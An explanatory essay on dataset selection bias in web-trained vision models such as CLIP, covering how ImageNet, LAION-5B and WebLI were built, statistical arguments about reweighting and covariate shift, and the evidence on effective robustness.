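# "Open-world" vision models and the bias of Internet images

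## What "open-world" means in computer vision and where the images come from

Computer vision is the part of computer science that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows and where they are. To train a vision model, researchers give it a large collection of images with labels or descriptions and adjust its internal parameters until its outputs match them. For years, the resulting models usually had a fixed list of categories. Many newer models have instead learned from hundreds of millions or billions of images that programs copied from the web together with the accompanying text. Researchers often call these models "open-world" because they should recognise things beyond a fixed list, in any surroundings. In *V-IRL*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) object to this name because developers both train and test such models on Internet images, which makes them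 "more open-Internet than open-world".

### Four recognition settings

Suppose a developer trains a model on labelled photographs of ten kinds of vehicle, including cars, buses and motorcycles. Someone then gives the model a photograph of an auto rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi that is not among the ten. The correct output depends on how the task is defined.

In the closed-set, or closed-world, setting, a model chooses from a fixed list of categories. If it has ten categories and none is "auto rickshaw", it has no correct output for an image of one. It divides its confidence among the ten and returns the category with the highest confidence, perhaps "motorcycle". *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines the closed-set setting as one in which every test image belongs to a training category. The test would therefore never include an auto rickshaw, so the score doesn't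 measure how the model handles one.

Open-set recognition lets a model reject an image as well as assign it to one of the ten categories. The model returns a score for whether the image belongs to any of them, and a low score means "unknown". The simplest method uses the model's highest confidence as that score, and it works surprisingly well. On the standard small benchmarks, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a model's accuracy on known categories and its ability to reject unknown ones. They also distinguish new categories from other changes in the images. An auto rickshaw is a new category for this model, but a bus in an unlit tunnel is a known category under new conditions, so open-set recognition in their sense does not cover it.

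In open-vocabulary recognition, the user supplies the list of category names. If the user adds "auto rickshaw", the model can select it even though nobody gave it a labelled training photograph of one. According to the survey *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), this is possible because the model learns from a modest set of labelled categories and also from image captions, or from another model already trained on image-text pairs. These additional sources cover far more words than any hand-labelled list. Researchers use this approach largely because labelling is expensive. COCO, a standard dataset for locating objects in images, has only 80 categories, and to add another, people would have to mark its location in many images.

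Open-world recognition originally meant learning new categories over time. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines an open-world system as one that flags objects from unfamiliar categories as unknown, has them labelled (in practice, by people), and then learns the new categories without retraining from scratch. For example, a system that had never been taught "auto rickshaw" could add it as a category this way. Most models now called open-world don't do this. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) uses "open world detection" as an umbrella term for several older fields, including open-vocabulary detection. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025), "open-world" means only that a model answers in free text instead of choosing from a list, and the paper acknowledges that the term is ambiguous.

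Free answers are also hard to grade, since "couch" is right when the label is "sofa", and "dog" is right but vague when the label is "pug". The same paper graded the model Qwen2VL 7B in several ways on common objects and places. The model scored 46.4% when its answer had to contain the exact label, and 78.7% when a language model judged whether the answer fitted.

In the loose modern sense, the one at issue in V-IRL, an open-world model is supposed to recognize any category in any surroundings. Open-vocabulary methods address the range of categories, but a longer list of names doesn't help a model recognize the bus in the tunnel. Recognizing it depends on the images the model was trained on, and whether anyone notices a failure depends on the test images.

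### Building ImageNet

Researchers developed much of modern object recognition using the ImageNet dataset. Deng, Dong and colleagues built it in three steps, which they describe in *ImageNet* (2009).

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English, rather than from a survey of what people encounter. WordNet groups synonyms into sets that each stand for one concept, and it has around 80,000 such sets for nouns.

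The team then sent each category's synonyms as queries to several search engines. The project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about one search result in ten could be expected to show the right category.

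Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the candidates. They saw a batch of images with a definition of the category and marked the images that contained it. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories required more votes, so "Burmese cat" needed more agreement than "cat". The instructions encouraged workers to accept objects that were partly hidden or in cluttered scenes, so the team was clearly trying for variety. Independent checkers later went through a sample of 80 categories and found 99.7% of the images correctly labelled.

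That figure is impressive, but it concerns only the labels. As *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, each label came from the search query, and the workers only confirmed or rejected it. They could not add a correct picture that no search engine had returned. In the 2009 version, about a fifth of the categories had very few images, in some cases because the web held few (the 2009 paper's example is "vespertilian bat").

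When researchers quote "ImageNet accuracy", they usually mean the score on a smaller benchmark drawn from this database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its settled form: 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered new pictures for validation and testing with the same search-and-vote procedure they used for the training images, then divided them randomly between the two sets. This is a sound way to rank algorithms, but a high score measures success only on pictures collected by that procedure.

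### How CLIP learns and classifies

Checking images by hand is slow. ImageNet took more than 25,000 workers for 14 million images, according to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement. OpenAI instead used text that people had already put online next to pictures. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web using 500,000 search queries, and trained the model CLIP on them. OpenAI released the model but, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), never released the pairs.

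CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Image and text vectors have the same number of entries, so a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which for an image vector *a* and a text vector *b* is *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). This equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

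The model trains on batches of image-text pairs. A batch might contain photographs of an auto rickshaw, a wedding cake, a football team and a kettle, each with its own text, such as "our ride in Jaipur" for the rickshaw. Four images and four texts make sixteen combinations, of which four are true pairs. Training changes both encoders so that their outputs become more similar for the four true pairs and less similar for the other twelve. In general, a batch of *N* pairs has *N* matches and *N*² − *N* mismatches. After enough batches, the outputs for photographs of auto rickshaws are similar to those for the words that tend to accompany them online. Nobody has to define the vehicle or confirm that the words describe it, so the text can be as indirect as "our ride in Jaipur".

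Zero-shot classification applies a trained model to a test for which it has had no labelled training examples. The tester writes each category name into a short phrase, such as "a photo of a bus" or "a photo of an auto rickshaw". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and the image encoder turns the photograph into another. The model's answer is the category whose phrase vector is most similar to the photograph's. Adding a category requires only one more phrase. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP raised the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 11.5% to 76.2%.

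The tester still supplies the list of names, 1,000 of them for ImageNet, and the procedure always picks one. If "auto rickshaw" is not on the list, the model labels a photograph of one as some other vehicle. "Zero-shot" means only that the model was given no examples labelled for the test. The 400 million web pairs used to train it may well include many pictures of auto rickshaws.

### From web crawl to training set

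OpenAI did not disclose its data, so others built a public substitute. LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION, is the best documented of the very large image-text datasets.

Schuhmann and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose recent snapshots each contain roughly three billion pages. From the pages' HTML, they extracted only the image tags with alt-text, a written description that a screen reader can read aloud or a browser can display if the image fails to load. Software then sorted the texts by language, and about 300 small rented computers downloaded the images. The team removed image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with duplicates and suspicious files.

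The last step, CLIP filtering, removed around 90% of some 50 billion images, far more than all the earlier steps. A CLIP model computed the similarity between each image and its text, and the team discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. Of the 5.85 billion pairs that remained, 2.32 billion are in English, 2.26 billion are in over 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have text whose language the software could not identify, often product or place names.

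OpenAI's original CLIP model was used to filter the English image-text pairs in LAION-5B. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) remarks that this closely connects OpenCLIP, the open-source counterpart trained on LAION data, to the original. If CLIP was poor at matching some kinds of pictures with their text, those pictures were more likely to be left out of LAION-5B. Outsiders cannot inspect the 400 million pairs CLIP was trained on to find out which kinds those were.

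Google's WebLI datasets show how much filtering can vary within one family of datasets. For *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) gathered 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages, then trained their model on only the best-scoring tenth of the pairs. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) built WebLI-100B from 100 billion pairs, using page titles as well as alt-text, and filtered out only harmful images and personal information. The dataset still reflects the web's own proportions. Seven languages that the team singled out as under-represented, including Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, each account for between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data.

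Both Google teams also removed images that nearly duplicated those in common test sets (68 sets for PaLI and more than 90 for WebLI-100B). This guards against a model scoring well because it trained on the test images. It does not remove any general resemblance between training and test images that comes from collecting both online.

### Samples, populations and kinds of test image

ImageNet, LAION-5B and WebLI are scraped datasets, which means their images were copied from web pages, search engines or photo-sharing sites. People had posted the images for other purposes. Drawing conclusions from such a dataset can lead to errors that statisticians already have common terms for.

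The target population is the set of images or scenes for which a test score is meant to estimate a model's performance, and it depends on how the model will be used. For a delivery robot, it might be every view from the pavements of one city. For an app that identifies household goods, it might be the contents of its users' homes, rich and poor. Researchers study this kind of case with Dollar Street, a dataset of household objects from homes in many countries that includes each household's income.

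Selection bias is error that arises when some members of the target population are more likely than others to enter the sample. A view of an auto rickshaw gets into LAION-5B only if someone photographed it, posted the photograph and wrote alt-text for it, and if the image and text matched well enough to pass the filter. Each of these steps can favour some views over others.

For example, suppose a model correctly labels 95% of bright, well-framed pictures of auto rickshaws and 60% of all other pictures of them. If bright, well-framed pictures make up 80% of the auto rickshaw pictures online but only 20% of those a street camera records, the model's accuracy will be 88% on scraped images and 67% on the street. Adding a million test images from the same websites would make the 88% estimate more precise, but no closer to 67%.

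Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model trained on and the images people test or use it on. Selection bias is a difference between a sample and the population it is meant to represent. If the training and test images share the same selection bias, there is little distribution shift between them, so the test score looks good and the shift appears only when people put the model to use.

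Researchers need test images from elsewhere to detect this, so three kinds of image recur in the evidence. Scraped images, like those in ImageNet, are cheap and plentiful, but they include only what somebody chose to post. People take commissioned photographs specifically for a dataset, following instructions about what to show and how. GeoDE, for example, contains 61,940 such photographs of 40 kinds of object, balanced across six world regions. Images tied to map coordinates, such as the street-view pictures that V-IRL gets through Google's mapping service, let a tester pick the place first and accept whatever the camera recorded there.

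## The case that these models know the Internet and not the world

Yang and colleagues make their charge in one short paragraph of V-IRL's review of earlier work. Their reasons are that images and benchmarks from the Internet are "unavoidably biased towards specific distributions", so they don't reflect the real world, and that developers both train and test open-world models entirely on such images. The paper's introduction suggests which bias they mean by describing the training images as "photogenic" and "object-centric" (attractive pictures with one main thing in view) and contrasting them with the variety and unpredictability of real scenes.

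The paragraph offers little evidence. For the first premise it cites only the paper that introduced GeoDE. The word "entirely" in the second is too strong, and the Internet datasets that Yang and colleagues list include Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from inside people's homes. Still, the second premise is nearly true of the models and tests that researchers use most. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 public models that link images with text. The training sets it describes, including OpenAI's 400 million pairs, WebLI and several selections from Common Crawl, all come from the web. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) notes that Open Images and COCO, which researchers widely use for both training and benchmarking, come from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

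The argument depends on both premises. Biased training images alone would be an ordinary engineering problem, because a test on other images would show where the model fails. A biased test alone might give a good model a misleading score. If both have the same bias, a model can perform badly on images from a large part of the world without the score revealing it.

### From the world to the dataset

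A little notation makes the argument precise. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability with which a scene *x* occurs in the target population, and let *s*(*x*) be the probability that such a scene reaches the web as an image that a scraper can collect. Scraped images then follow a second distribution, *Q*(*x*):

*Q*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) *P*(*x*) / *S*

Here *S* is the average of *s*(*x*) over the whole target population. Dividing by it only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so *Q*(*x*) is proportional to *s*(*x*)*P*(*x*). *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) derives this relation from Bayes' rule for selection bias in general, not just for images.

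If *s*(*x*) is the same for every scene, it cancels out and *Q* equals *P*. A scraped dataset would then be a fair sample of the world even if only one scene in a billion got online. The bias comes from variation in *s*(*x*), whatever its average.

A model such as CLIP, which learns from pictures and their text together, is also affected by what people choose to write. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that people who caption images systematically omit some kinds of information, and that models trained on the captions do badly at reasoning that depends on it. For example, someone might post a photograph of a stove online with the words "finally moved in!", which don't help a model learn what a stove is called.

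### A worked example with stoves

As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of the world's stoves have an oven and the other 70% are single burners, and that people are ten times as likely to post a picture of a stove with an oven as one of a single burner. For every 70 pictures of single burners on the web, there would then be 300 of stoves with ovens, which would make up 81% of all stove pictures.

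Model A recognises 95% of the stoves with ovens and 65% of the single burners. Model B recognises 99% and 60%.

| | Share of the world's stoves | Share of web images | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves with ovens | 30% | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| Single burners | 70% | 19% | 65% | 60% |
| All stoves, in web proportions | | | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| All stoves, in world proportions | | | 74.0% | 71.7% |

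On a web test, model A scores 0.81 × 95 + 0.19 × 65 = 89.3%. In the world's kitchens, it would score 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 65 = 74%. The web test overstates model A's accuracy by 15 points and model B's by 20.

The inflated score matters more because the test also ranks the models in the wrong order. Model B scores 4 points higher than Model A on ovens and 5 points lower on burners, so it scores higher overall wherever ovens make up more than five-ninths of the stoves, or about 56%. Ovens exceed that share on the web but not in the world. A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps whichever does best on the web test will therefore choose B over A and record the change as an improvement.

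Training can add to this effect. Standard training reduces the average error over the dataset, and in a scraped dataset ovens account for 81% of that average. If a model can improve on one kind of stove only by getting worse on the other, training will favor a change that gains four points on ovens and loses five on burners, because it lowers the average error. The change also improves the score on a scraped test set, which has the same proportions.

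### Why size and reweighting don't remove the bias

As with the auto rickshaws, more web images would only make the wrong figure more precise. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows how much even a slight bias can reduce the accuracy of opinion polls. Using survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and having that support recorded. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of around 400. The large sample would also look far more trustworthy, because the usual margin of error depends on the number of answers and not on who gave them.

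Statisticians can correct for this bias by giving each image a weight proportional to 1/*s*(*x*). In the stove example, each picture of an oven would count one-tenth as much as a picture of a burner. In a web test of 1,000 images, the 811 ovens would have a total weight of 81 and the 189 burners a total weight of 189. Ovens would again make up 30% of the total, and model A's weighted score would be 74%. Cortes and colleagues prove that this method works in general. They also point out that the tester needs *s*(*x*) only for the images in the sample, and only up to a constant factor, so the tester need only know that ovens are ten times as likely as burners to appear.

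That factor of ten is hard to estimate. Cortes and colleagues suggest using a large unlabeled sample of the true population and counting how often each kind of case occurs there and how often it ended up in the biased sample. For stoves, this would mean visiting randomly chosen kitchens, and for open-world vision, collecting a random sample of the scenes that people, robots or cameras encounter. Anyone who had such a sample could label part of it and use that part as the test.

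A tester can partly correct a biased sample by post-stratification, which *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) describes. The tester divides the sample into groups, such as countries, and weights each group to match its known share of the population. This cannot correct bias within a group. Even if India's images were weighted by its population, they would still be the images that people in India chose to post.

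Reweighting also fails completely where *s*(*x*) is zero, because no weight can make up for a missing image. The proof by Cortes and colleagues assumes that every case has some chance of selection. Goldman and Tsotsos object that this is false for scraped datasets, since an image that isn't online cannot enter one. Suppose a tenth of the world's stoves were clay hearths that nobody had ever posted a picture of. The model might recognise all the hearths or none of them, so its true accuracy on stoves could lie anywhere in a ten-point range, and no number of web images would narrow it.

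Very small values of *s*(*x*) cause a milder form of the same problem. If people posted pictures of hearths a thousand times less often than pictures of ovens, each hearth picture would need a thousand times the weight, and the corrected score would depend heavily on a few photographs. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that this method's errors can become excessively large when selection bias is strong.

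The problem that Yang and colleagues describe also differs from the textbook problem in its test data. Cortes and colleagues correct only the training sample, because they assume that the test cases come from the true population. Under that assumption, a developer who forgot to correct for the bias would at least get a bad test score. If the test images are also scraped from the Internet, the score won't reveal the mistake.

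### The history of the dataset-bias argument

Computer vision researchers worried about this well before CLIP. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) criticised Caltech 101, then the usual test for recognising many kinds of object. It showed images made by averaging all the pictures in a category, pixel by pixel. Many of the objects were still easy to recognise, because they tended to sit in the centre of the picture, in a stereotyped pose and with little clutter around them. If their position and pose had varied, the averages would have been nearly uniform blurs. An algorithm could exploit these regularities and then fail on pictures that lacked them.

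They also discussed PASCAL, a 2005 recognition contest with two test sets. The organisers took the first from the same sources as the training images and the second from new ones, including Google image search and local photographs. The contestants did worse on the second. In the first set, the background alone was often enough to identify the category, since most car pictures, for example, showed a street, a car park or a building. In the second, the background was much less informative, and for bicycles it was almost useless. A good score on the first set could therefore come partly from recognising typical backgrounds, such as the places where people photograph cars.

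In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) argued that computer vision datasets kept becoming "closed worlds unto themselves", even though each was meant to capture the visual world better than the last. In much of machine learning, they wrote, the dataset is the world an algorithm has to deal with, but a vision dataset is supposed to represent a world outside itself. They described the field's history as a series of reactions. Researchers tired of professional stock photographs and turned to untidy pictures from the Internet. When they found that these showed one object in the middle, they collected cluttered scenes. When those datasets seemed too small, they built very large ones, including ImageNet.

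Part of their evidence was that both people and software could often tell which dataset a picture came from. They also trained simple classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. At finding pictures that contain a car, the classifiers averaged 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. (The score is average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without, up to a maximum of 100.) The car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on ImageNet and averaged 34.4 on the other five datasets.

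These drops reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets as well as bias. When the task was to find people, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on ImageNet, mostly because two of the others were very easy. The classifiers were also far weaker than current models. The general pattern is still clear, and Torralba and Efros judged existing datasets to be "better than nothing, but not by much" for training real-world systems.

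They suggested several causes. Datasets overrepresent certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. Photographers also tend to show objects in similar ways, and when Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. People who label images may use different words for the same thing. Finally, a dataset may contain too few images without a given object. If every picture with water also has a boat, a boat classifier can score well by detecting water. Yang and colleagues' complaint about photogenic, object-centric images concerns the first two causes.

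Most of the datasets in the 2011 comparison came from the Internet, which complicates the charge against open-world models. If scraped datasets differ so much from one another, there is no single Internet distribution for a model to learn. Each way of searching and filtering has its own *s*(*x*) and therefore its own *Q*. But comparing scraped datasets cannot reveal a bias that they all share. If every dataset over-represented ovens tenfold, a classifier could move from one to another without losing accuracy and still do badly in most kitchens. Torralba and Efros suspected that photographers' habits might be such a bias. They also saw that it would be hard to measure, because comparing a dataset with the real visual world would require another dataset, which might have its own bias.

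Their talk on the paper came closer to V-IRL's version of the argument. The slides, reused that autumn in the University of Washington's computer vision seminar *CSE 590V* (2011), describe the Internet as a tremendous store of visual data but "not random samples of visual world". They compare pictures of Paris from Flickr with ones from Google Street View, which V-IRL later used. According to the slides, people take photographs on holiday and want them to be recognisable or interesting. Although the speakers were two of the people who did most to establish the argument, they expected the trend towards large datasets to ease the problem.

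*Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, including Torralba and Efros, 2012) presents a model meant to separate the bias from the useful information by using two sets of weights. One set captures what is peculiar to each dataset, and the other, called the "visual world" weights, captures what all the datasets have in common. Like the 2011 comparison, this method misses any bias that every dataset shares, because that bias would end up in the visual-world weights.

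In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) listed the belief that image datasets represent "real images found in the wild" as a common myth. They wrote that neural networks might beat people on ImageNet but would definitely not do so on pictures from the wild. They cited the 2011 results as support and did not run their own comparison of people and networks.

The argument also applies to images from outside the web. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) applies the idea of closed worlds to first-person video datasets. It warns that models trained on this material, much of it Western, filmed in kitchens and narrated in English, may do worse in other cultures, languages and activities. Every collection method has its own *s*(*x*), so avoiding the Internet doesn't by itself produce a fair sample of the world.

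### What the critics still have to show

So far, the argument establishes only that a scraped test could be badly wrong. How wrong it is depends on two facts about the world, and Meng's analysis shows how they combine. Let *a*(*x*) be a model's accuracy on scenes of kind *x*. The difference between its score on the web and its score in the world is then

Cov(*s*, *a*) / *S*

where Cov(*s*, *a*) is the covariance between selection and accuracy over the target population. It is positive when the model does better on the scenes that are likelier to reach the web.

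Suppose one oven in 100 and one burner in 1,000 get online, which keeps the ratio of ten to one. With only two kinds of stove, the covariance is the product of their shares, the difference in *s* and the difference in accuracy. For model A, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.01 − 0.001) × (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.000567. The average chance of selection, *S*, is 0.0037. Dividing the covariance by *S* gives 0.153, the same 15-point gap as before. If either difference were zero, the gap would be zero. For example, a model that recognised 90% of both kinds would score 90% both on the web and in the world, whatever the mix of stoves online.

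The critics therefore have to show first that *s*(*x*) varies strongly. Because *s*(*x*)/*S* equals *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), they can compare how common something is in scraped images with how common it is in the target population, without tracing how each picture got online. But they have to decide what the target population is. Torralba and Efros remarked that it makes little sense to speak of an unbiased picture of the world without naming an observer and a task, since a wandering person and a wandering bird see very different things. V-IRL's charge refers to "the real world" without specifying either. The same web images could be a fair sample for an app that sorts holiday photographs but a very poor one for a delivery robot.

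They also have to show that models do worse where *s*(*x*) is low, which doesn't follow from the first point. Single burners make up only 19% of the stove pictures in the example, but a dataset with a million stove pictures would still have 190,000 of them, which may be plenty to learn from. The covariance could even be negative. People often post things because they are unusual, and Torralba and Efros noticed that ImageNet had a lot of racing cars. If unusual things are harder to recognise, a test on web images could underestimate how well a model recognises ordinary ones.

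Even a clear drop in accuracy would not establish its cause. Single burners might be harder to recognise because they are small and stand in dim rooms, and a model trained on equal numbers of both kinds might still do worse on them. The web test would be just as misleading in that case, but the training images would not be the cause. The critics need labelled images from outside the web to support the claim that the models know the Internet and not the world, and they need to separate the effect of how rare a thing is online from the effect of how hard it is to see.

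## The case that enough web data covers the world

Researchers who train models on web data mostly accept that it is skewed. They reply that a training set only needs enough examples of each thing for a model to learn it, whatever the proportions. The web is so large, they argue, that even things people rarely post can appear there millions of times.

OpenAI tried to cover a wide range of subjects when it collected CLIP's training images. For each of its 500,000 search queries it kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs, so that popular subjects would not crowd out rare ones. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues describe the hope that such a large and varied dataset will make all data "effectively in-distribution", meaning that no image the model is later given will differ much from its training images, but they call this "a naive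 assumption". As an example of poor performance on images the training set did not cover, they cite CLIP's 88% accuracy on MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digit recognition on which people score 99.75%.

### Counts and proportions

In the notation of the previous section, a scraped training set of *N* images should contain about *N* × *Q*(*x*) images of kind *x*. If a model needs *m* of them to learn that kind, a dataset of *m*/*Q*(*x*) images is large enough, however small the share *Q*(*x*) is, as long as it isn't zero.

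WebLI-100B, Google's dataset of 100 billion pairs, is the largest test of this reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that English accounts for 35.4% of it and Telugu, a language of southern India, for 0.036%. They also made two smaller datasets by drawing random samples from the full one. Since the samples are random, the proportions stay the same and only the counts change:

| Dataset | English pairs | Telugu pairs | Maori pairs |
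|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 354 million | 360,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 3.5 billion | 3.6 million | 100,000 |
| 100 billion | 35 billion | 36 million | 1 million |

English outnumbers Telugu by almost a thousand to one in every row, but 36 million pairs is about 28 times the number of images in the ImageNet challenge's training set.

Wang and colleagues trained models on all three datasets for the same number of steps. This meant one pass through the full dataset, ten through the middle one or a hundred through the smallest, so any difference between models came from new material, not longer training. Going from 10 billion pairs to 100 billion barely helped on ImageNet, where the largest model's zero-shot error fell from 25.6% to 24.9%. It helped more with matching pictures to captions in languages that are rare online, including Telugu. The team attributes this to the web's "long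 tail" of concepts so uncommon that only an enormous dataset contains enough examples of them.

This is good evidence that counts matter, though a count for a whole language doesn't show what the images depict. If most of the 36 million Telugu pairs showed film stars and wedding halls, pictures of ordinary kitchens could still be scarce. Proportions also still mattered at this scale. Wang and colleagues write that the combined share of the seven rare languages, 0.8%, "prevents sufficient model learning" of the concepts found in those languages and regions. When they raised each of these languages to 1% of the training examples, which for Telugu meant using each pair about 28 times as often, results improved in the rare languages and fell slightly in the common ones.

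### When a skewed training set teaches the right answer

There is also a mathematical argument for training on skewed data. In what statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of images differs between training and use, but the right label for any given image stays the same. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, with enough data, ordinary training on the skewed sample without reweighting is then as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the model is "well-specified", meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the correct label probabilities for every image.

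The stove example shows why flexibility matters. Training favoured model B over model A because ovens are more common online, so a smaller gain on ovens outweighed a larger loss on single burners. A well-specified model has one setting of its parameters that is right for both kinds of stove, and that setting gives the lowest average error whatever the proportions are. The only effect of the skew is that the model has fewer burners to learn from.

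Ge and colleagues also calculate how much this costs. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the model's excess error in the target population is at most proportional to

Tr(*I*<sub>T</sub> *I*<sub>S</sub><sup>−1</sup>) / *n*

where *n* is the number of training images. *I*<sub>S</sub> and *I*<sub>T</sub> are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a typical image from the training source (S) or the target population (T) reveals about the right parameters. Tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

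Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has one parameter for ovens and another for burners. The trace is then the sum of *P*/*Q* over the two kinds, 0.30/0.81 + 0.70/0.19, or about 4.1. If the training images had the same proportions as the world, it would be 1 + 1 = 2. With a tenfold bias in what people post, this model therefore needs only about twice as many training images, a small increase for anyone who can scrape billions. But if nobody posted a clay hearth, *Q* for hearths would be zero and the sum would be infinite.

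Ge and colleagues suggest that today's very large models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. That is plausible, but the cases they work through are linear regression, logistic regression and phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements that lack its sign), all far simpler than CLIP. For models that aren't flexible enough, they show that ordinary training is no longer the best choice and weighting can be better, though weighting again raises the problem of estimating *s*(*x*).

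The other condition, that an image has the same right label everywhere, can fail too. A dark photograph of a metal ring could equally show part of an oven's hob or a single burner. A model trained on web images, where 81% of stoves have ovens, should predict "oven", but "burner" is the better guess worldwide because 70% of stoves are single burners. More web images would only raise the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. Names also vary by place. Americans call a snack "chips" that people in Britain call "crisps", and a model that learns from captions will favour the word used by whichever group posts more.

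CLIP models seem to cope with skewed training data better than older vision models. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data*, counted how often each ImageNet category appears in several web datasets and compared the counts with the models' accuracy on each category. CLIP's accuracy depended less on frequency than that of conventional classifiers, and the link weakened as the datasets grew.

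Part of the reason is how CLIP trains. A conventional classifier compares every image with all 1,000 categories, so the common ones compete with the rare ones at every step. CLIP compares an image only with the texts in the same batch. In one of Wen and colleagues' datasets, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 of the categories, so an image of something rare was compared with fewer common categories. When the researchers made a conventional classifier choose from a small random subset of categories at each step, its predictions also became less biased towards common categories.

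The protection has limits. Wen and colleagues also cut some categories to a single picture or none, then trained CLIP from scratch on about 450,000 image-text pairs, and the model failed on those categories. They add that large CLIP models are still much more accurate on some categories than others, even though frequency explains little of the variation.

### Effective robustness

CLIP's performance on tests that differed from ImageNet persuaded many researchers in 2021. Raw scores on such tests are hard to interpret, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the other tests too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted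 test but loses far more of its accuracy.

They therefore introduced effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test beyond what its accuracy on the standard test predicts:

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

For a model *f*, acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, usually ImageNet, and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. The function *β* is the prediction. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet models and fitted a line. The points lie close to a straight line if each accuracy *p* is first converted to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The prediction is then

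logit(*β*(*x*)) = *w* × logit(*x*) + *b*

where *w* is the slope and *b* the intercept. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on five shifted test sets and reports a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. An ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, CLIP's own score, has a logit of 1.16. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.61, which converts back to about 35%. If a model with that ImageNet score got 50% on the shifted images, its effective robustness would be 15 points.

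Before CLIP, almost nothing raised this number. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 designed or trained specifically to be robust, and found that most techniques gave no benefit on unmodified photographs from new sources. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but even that added only a point or two at best on ImageNetV2 and similar tests. One model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

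According to OpenAI, zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on tests with different kinds of images. OpenAI compared conventional models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. When its researchers trained a classifier on ImageNet using CLIP's image vectors, the ImageNet score rose by almost 10 points, but the average on seven other datasets did not improve. OpenAI concluded that CLIP's benchmark scores were "much more representative of its performance in the wild", and that people could apply the model to "nearly arbitrary" classification tasks.

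This looked like progress towards open-world vision. For years, better ImageNet models had moved along the same line, but this model departed from it without any training for the new tests. A model that still recognises a banana in a sketch appears to have learned what bananas look like, not just how ImageNet's photographers framed them.

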